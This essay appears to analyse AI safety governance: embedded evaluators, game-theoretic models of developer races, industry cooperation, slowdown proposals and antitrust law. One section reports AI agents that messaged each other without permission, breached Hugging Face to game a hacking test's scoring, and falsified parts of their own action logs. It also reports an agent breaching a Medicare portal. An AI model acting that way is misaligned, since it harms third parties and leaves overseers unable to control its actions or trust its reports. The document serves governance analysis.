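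The best reply is that METR has already published a report that was inconvenient for its host, Anthropic. The report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, alarmed some people in the field, who have called for new regulation, according to NPR. Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen fits Accenture much better than METR, which is less dependent on developers than Andersen was on Enron. Enron paid Andersen tens of millions of dollars a year, while METR takes no fees for its assessments and said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

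State power doesn't guarantee good supervision either. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. To supervise AI better, a government will need skilled evaluators and tested procedures, which the current pilots may help create.

Karpf is still right about restraint, because METR can report that a company has probably crossed a threshold but can't make it slow down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such work "may not amount to much" if it has little influence on real decisions. Anthropic could also end METR's access just when the findings would cost the company money, whereas a bank can't dismiss a supervisor whose findings it dislikes. Congress could remove that option by requiring companies to give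 access, without first settling what makes a model safe.

### What six days at OpenAI revealed

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of what voluntary access can achieve. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices. They had planned to stay for two days, but when they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller records. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

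METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a hacking test's automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. Earlier reports, including one by The Decoder, said that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they could already produce them. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the records that the researchers examined, agents had falsified small parts of the account of their own actions.

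This supports the claim that good rules need inside knowledge. A legislator who had read only the early reports might have required developers to lock away the answers to their tests. That rule would have missed the real problems, which were that the agents could cooperate without permission and that some could tamper with the records an inspector would use.

The same investigation shows the limits of access that depends on the company's permission. OpenAI chose which dates and questions the researchers could examine. They could not assess its planned fixes, and OpenAI had another security failure in September. The METR team also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry.

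OpenAI was also selective about what it made public. Forlini notes that the company's 37-page report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

### The breach that Australia heard about late

Hugging Face noticed the intruders and told the public, but the Australian government seems to have depended on someone else to tell it about a breach. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

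OpenAI's most impressive act of openness, its long account of the Hugging Face attack, was published on August 26, before Australia had heard about the earlier breach. If OpenAI hadn't yet discovered that breach, its monitoring had failed for much longer than the week it took to trace the Hugging Face attack. If it already knew, it left a government unable to check its own systems or warn anyone affected. Either way, Australians had to rely on a foreign company to discover the breach and choose to tell them.

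A reporting law would help only if the reports reached the people affected. California requires developers to report critical incidents to state officials, which does little for a victim in Canberra. A duty to notify victims directly, with a deadline counted from when the company finds the breach, would come closer to solving the problem. Companies would also need good monitoring, because they can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed.

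Even a legal duty to report doesn't ensure that warnings arrive quickly, so someone has to enforce the deadline. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, must report serious data breaches to the country's privacy regulator. An audit found that 117 of 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25 each took at least 50 days to report, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

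### Would open weights restrain the leading companies?

Publishing a model's weights is the most radical kind of openness because it lets anyone run, study or change the model without the developer's permission. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that this would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Meta had a commercial interest in the argument, since it earned its money from advertising rather than selling access to models. But independent researchers have made a similar case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), where Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models spread the power to decide how AI should behave and are easier for outsiders to examine. They also warn that nobody can withdraw such a model or easily monitor its use.

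Free models could weaken the race by making winning less profitable. In the two-company example, with a prize of 100, rushing gains a company 30 on average but adds danger equivalent to a loss of 10. If free alternatives cut the prize to 30, rushing would gain only 9, less than the loss from added danger, so both companies would do better to be careful. The present market is far from that point. Anthropic's sales soared even though its customers could download capable models for free.

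The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the dangers of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that sharing research and code would mostly be good in the short run, because useful technology would spread faster. But as AI became much more powerful, openness could make the race between developers closer and leave the leader less time for safety. Suppose the leading developer is twelve months ahead. It can spend six months on extra safety work and still finish first. If it publishes enough of its methods for a rival to get within two months, even three months of extra safety work would put it behind.

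Under Anthropic's current policy, one of its promises to delay a model applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. The more its rivals learn from its research, the less often that promise will apply. But a company with a long lead might use it to gain power instead of making its models safer, and open weights would give everyone else some protection against that.

Bostrom didn't conclude that developers should keep everything secret. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and keep watch over its plans and goals. A developer can publish a better safeguard, for example, without publishing the methods that make its model more capable. (The racing models give a reason for caution even about publishing a company's progress, since a narrow lead that everyone can see may tempt both sides to cut corners.)

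The embedded evaluators come close to what Bostrom recommended. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR told the public how dangerous it judged the company's research to be, but withheld details that might have helped competitors. The public has to take much of that judgement on trust, which is easier if the company can't choose, limit or dismiss the evaluators.

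## Can rival developers cooperate on safety without being compelled?

An evaluator inside one company can't stop the company's rivals from racing ahead. Developers would have to act together to slow the race, and in 2026 several of their leaders said they wanted to.

Developers have shared knowledge for years, but they have never agreed on a joint slowdown. A developer that warns a rival about a new way of bypassing safeguards loses almost nothing, and the warning may protect them both. Slowing down, however, means losing sales to any rival that keeps going.

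### Five conditions for cooperation

The standard account is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, even if it competes in every other way. They identify five conditions that make such cooperation more likely.

| Condition | What it means | What could strengthen it |
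|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Each company expects the others to be careful. | Outside checks whose results rivals can see |
| **Shared upside** | Everyone gains a lot if all are careful. | Joint research on safeguards that all can use |
| **Low exposure** | A careful company loses little if a rival cheats. | Early warning of cheating |
| **Low advantage** | A cheat gains little. | Fines or lost customers |
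| **Shared downside** | Everyone suffers if nobody is careful. | Evidence that one company's accident would hurt the whole industry |

Trust alone isn't enough. In the original two-company race, cheating raises a company's payoff by 20 whatever its rival does, so a company does better by cheating even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. Suppose inspections cut the payoff for cheating against a careful rival from 65 to 40. Being careful is then the better choice if the company is more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful too. If early warning also raises a careful company's payoff against a cheat from 5 to 20, that threshold falls to 50%.

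A shared risk can lead companies to cooperate on safety, as it did in the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects members' plants and spreads good practice.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, asks AI developers to think in a similar way and to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been their own failure. Their customers have given them little commercial reason to do so, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales kept growing quickly after the attack.

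### A promise with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a safety pledge that companies may refuse to make but are punished for breaking.

Two teams race for a prize of 10,000. A careful team needs 100 rounds to finish. A hasty team moves one and a half times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Suppose that risk is 50%, and ignore the small payments teams collect along the way.

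Two careful teams finish together and split the prize, so each earns 50 per round. Two hasty teams finish in about 67 rounds and would each earn 75 per round, but the risk of disaster halves this to 37.5. If only one team is hasty, it takes the whole prize and earns 75 per round on average, while the careful team gets nothing. Both teams therefore tend to be hasty, although each would earn more if both were careful. At these speeds, this conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%.

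Han and colleagues then let the teams promise to be careful before the race starts. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one team breaks the promise, the other can punish it, which cuts the offending team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. In the most favourable case they examine, punishing slows the punisher only from 1 to 0.7, so it then moves faster than the offender.

The researchers simulated a population of teams that tended to copy whichever strategy earned most. Over much of the range where teams are tempted to rush, the winning strategy was to make the promise, keep it, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refused to promise. A team that refused therefore couldn't exploit a rival's restraint. Some cheats survived when punishing them hurt the punisher as much as it hurt them. Punishment by an outside institution worked about as well as punishment by a rival, and a weaker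 penalty produced less safety.

The model also supports keeping the promise voluntary. When Han and colleagues punished every hasty team in the model, whether or not it had promised anything, they also deterred haste at low levels of risk, where they consider it beneficial. But their "low" risk includes a 30% chance of disaster, and the model counts only the racers' own losses. That may be reasonable when a company risks only its own product, but not when a catastrophe would kill outsiders, who would want protection from companies that refused to promise as well as from those that broke their promises.

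Punishment also requires someone to notice the cheating. Teams in the model can see when a rival breaks its promise, but a real developer can't tell whether a rival has quietly skipped a test. This is one reason Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan.

### What rivals have shared

The main channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in frontier models.

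Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how the sharing works are public. Sharing is voluntary. Some secrecy makes sense, since a published list of ways to defeat safeguards would help attackers. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the forum has passed on many important warnings or hardly any.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They turned off some of the usual safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved, and both published their results that August.

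| | Anthropic tested OpenAI's models | OpenAI tested Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **What it looked for** | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, attempts to undermine oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, making up facts, scheming |
| **Good results** | o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. | Claude was good at following the developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them. |
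| **Bad results** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some flattery. | Claude was easier than o3 to talk out of its safeguards. It made up fewer facts, but partly by declining up to 70% of the questions in some tests. |

Anthropic and OpenAI examined each other's models with tests that the models' makers hadn't designed. Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is especially credible because it helped a competitor. But the models were already on sale, so the results couldn't have stopped a dangerous release, and neither company had promised to delay any release if the other found a fault.

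In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed more sensitive information, each giving up a little commercial secrecy. OpenAI first published figures on how well its models had learned from text over several years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In December, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve.

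Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. For instance, training chatbots on human ratings of their answers made them better behaved and much more useful. A company that shares such a technique may help a rival win customers.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

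Calls for a slowdown used to come mostly from outside the companies. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

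In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing alone. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The employees' appeal to government suggests that they didn't expect their companies to restrain themselves.

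Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He thought even one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

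He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outside evaluators check that they have. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman published their own plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying "there are no limits", since the limits are supposed to evolve.

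| Proposal | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff appeal, July** | US support for an international framework to slow AI | Nobody |
| **Amodei's first step, September** | Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| **Amodei's second step** | Common safety standards and limits on pace among developers in democracies | Nobody |
| **Amodei's third step** | Coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments | Nobody |
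| **Altman and Brockman's limits, November** | Proof of safeguards before AI passes each level of ability | Nobody |

Embedded evaluators are the only part that companies have put into practice. They make a slowdown easier to verify, but having let them in does not oblige either Anthropic or OpenAI to slow down.

### The trouble with perplexity as a speed limit

Developers need a common measure to set a shared limit, and OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. The pretraining loss that Pachocki discussed is the logarithm of perplexity.

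Perplexity is a useful yardstick because developers already measure it and it reflects improvements in training methods that a count of computing operations misses. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to relying on perplexity alone. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out these objections with figures.

His objection about reinforcement learning matters because a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, against o3's 149. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

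Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the reported figure looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If a limit applied only to the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of training exercises in reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

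A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models of similar perplexity released at different times. Their abilities grew about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a fixed limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they would follow it, especially once companies had a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

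Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures would make cheating harder, but it would give developers more to disagree about, since each would prefer the measures on which its own models have the most room to grow.

### When is cooperation illegal?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that limit competition. In the United States, the main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Askell and colleagues use price wars to explain why such laws exist. Just as racing developers would all be safer if they agreed to be careful, companies in a price war would all earn more if they agreed to stop. But customers benefit from the lower prices.

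American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", which means companies can't defend them by showing they had good reasons.

Sharing safety tests is probably legal. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and incident sharing, as long as companies didn't also exchange prices or release plans. But if two developers agreed never to sell their safest models below a certain price, the agreement would probably be illegal, even if they spent the extra money on safety research.

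A joint pause is much more doubtful because it restricts output. In a 2023 paper on coordinated pausing, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four ways to arrange one. Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails a safety test. | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
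| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails. | Uncertain, because one company's failure still stops another's work |
| A law requires the pause. | None |

A pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, check on one another and punish cheats, as they do in Han's model. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that these same features help prove that the companies made an agreement. Arguing that the agreement made people safer might not help the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

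### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the July staff appeal and the other leaders' quick public support for Amodei.

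The plaintiffs object to rivals privately agreeing to hold back, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Those alleging collusion will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Courts have refused to infer an agreement merely because competitors behaved alike, and several executives praising the same essay doesn't amount to one. The companies' later conduct doesn't look much like a coordinated slowdown, either. OpenAI paused in September after a security failure of its own, and both it and Anthropic launched new flagship models in November.

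Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. Companies that lose a case brought by customers may have to pay them three times their losses, and the litigation can take years. A general counsel who reads that the plaintiffs are using a public appeal as evidence may well advise colleagues not to sign the next appeal.

### Waiver, guidance or cartel?

Amodei foresaw this problem in his essay. He asked the US government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, which would require a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Huamani reports that Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

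Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests several ways to make the law clearer.

- Congress could amend a law that protects joint research ventures. Courts must weigh the benefits of such ventures, and companies that register them can limit any damages to the actual loss. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.
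- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about hacking threats without breaking antitrust law.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission opened a public inquiry on new guidelines in February 2026. In reply, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that cooperation in AI can strengthen competition and that the agencies should worry about whether it restricts output, raises prices or suppresses innovation. ITIF, a technology think tank, asked in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) for explicit protection for low-risk information sharing, such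 as sharing anonymous or older data.

Guidelines wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. They would probably still be enough for sharing knowledge, because the companies' main problem there is uncertainty about a law they are unlikely to be breaking. A binding agreement to pause would need an act of Congress to be legally safe.

Many specialists don't want Congress to grant a formal antitrust exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

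Their suspicion has an economic basis. Developers might profit from slowing down together, although any one of them would lose customers by slowing down alone. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep up with one another. If they agreed to halve this, each would save $5 billion without losing ground to the other two. They could also keep charging full price for their existing models. Anthropic has cut prices when it launched new models, so it could profit from fewer launches.

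Because companies can profit from slowing down together, their willingness to do so is weak evidence of how much they care about safety, though profit doesn't make a slowdown dangerous or insincere. A legislature could make an exemption harder to abuse by having a public body decide when a pause begins and ends. It could also require the companies to put their savings from the pause into safety work, which would remove much of the profit.

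### Rivals who stay out

Even a lawful agreement may fail if an important developer won't join. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron promoted. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

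These absences do limited harm to alert sharing. Google and Meta already belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, so they have other ways to exchange warnings with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each additional member makes the system more useful, and a company gains little by staying out.

An outsider can gain a great deal when other companies agree to slow down. Suppose the companies in an agreement are nine months ahead of their best outside rival, and they halve their speed while the rival continues as before. The rival will catch up in 18 months. In that time the members will have made nine months of progress, which gives them nine extra months for safety work. After that, they must speed up again or fall behind. The rival therefore limits how long the slowdown can last, but the members still benefit from it. If the rival depends on copying the leaders, it will also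 slow down when they do, and the members will have longer.

American developers and officials mostly worry about China, where open-weight models are getting closer to the frontier. Amodei hopes pacing can preserve the American lead, and he leaves agreement with authoritarian governments to his third step because compliance would be hard to verify. Chinese developers haven't entirely rejected cooperation. Zhipu AI was among the companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, which is much easier than slowing development.

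Bucknall and colleagues think rival countries can cooperate more easily on some areas of safety than on others, depending on how much the work would reveal or how far it would advance dangerous abilities. They consider verification research a promising choice. The two sides could work on ways of checking what a computing centre is doing without trusting each other, and any later agreement to slow down would need those checks.

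### Cooperation with a regulator behind it

Industries have tried to police themselves before. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry ran for itself. People generally consider INPO more successful. One likely reason is that it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and punish plant owners. Responsible Care had no such backing. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing pollution no faster than other chemical companies.

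This fits the experience of AI developers so far. They have tested one another's models and published sensitive figures, though no law required it. But when they discuss slowing down, they turn to governments. Staff addressed their appeal to Washington, and Amodei writes that some of the coordination in his second step "will require government support". A law that required every frontier developer to pause at the same danger level would largely remove the antitrust problem and protect careful companies from rivals who refused to join, at least within the country that passed it.

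Regulators may need the companies' cooperation too. A limit on pace like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act would need a measure that developers couldn't easily cheat. Pachocki and Kaplan have both published their companies' figures, so outsiders can now begin to test their arguments about which measure to use.
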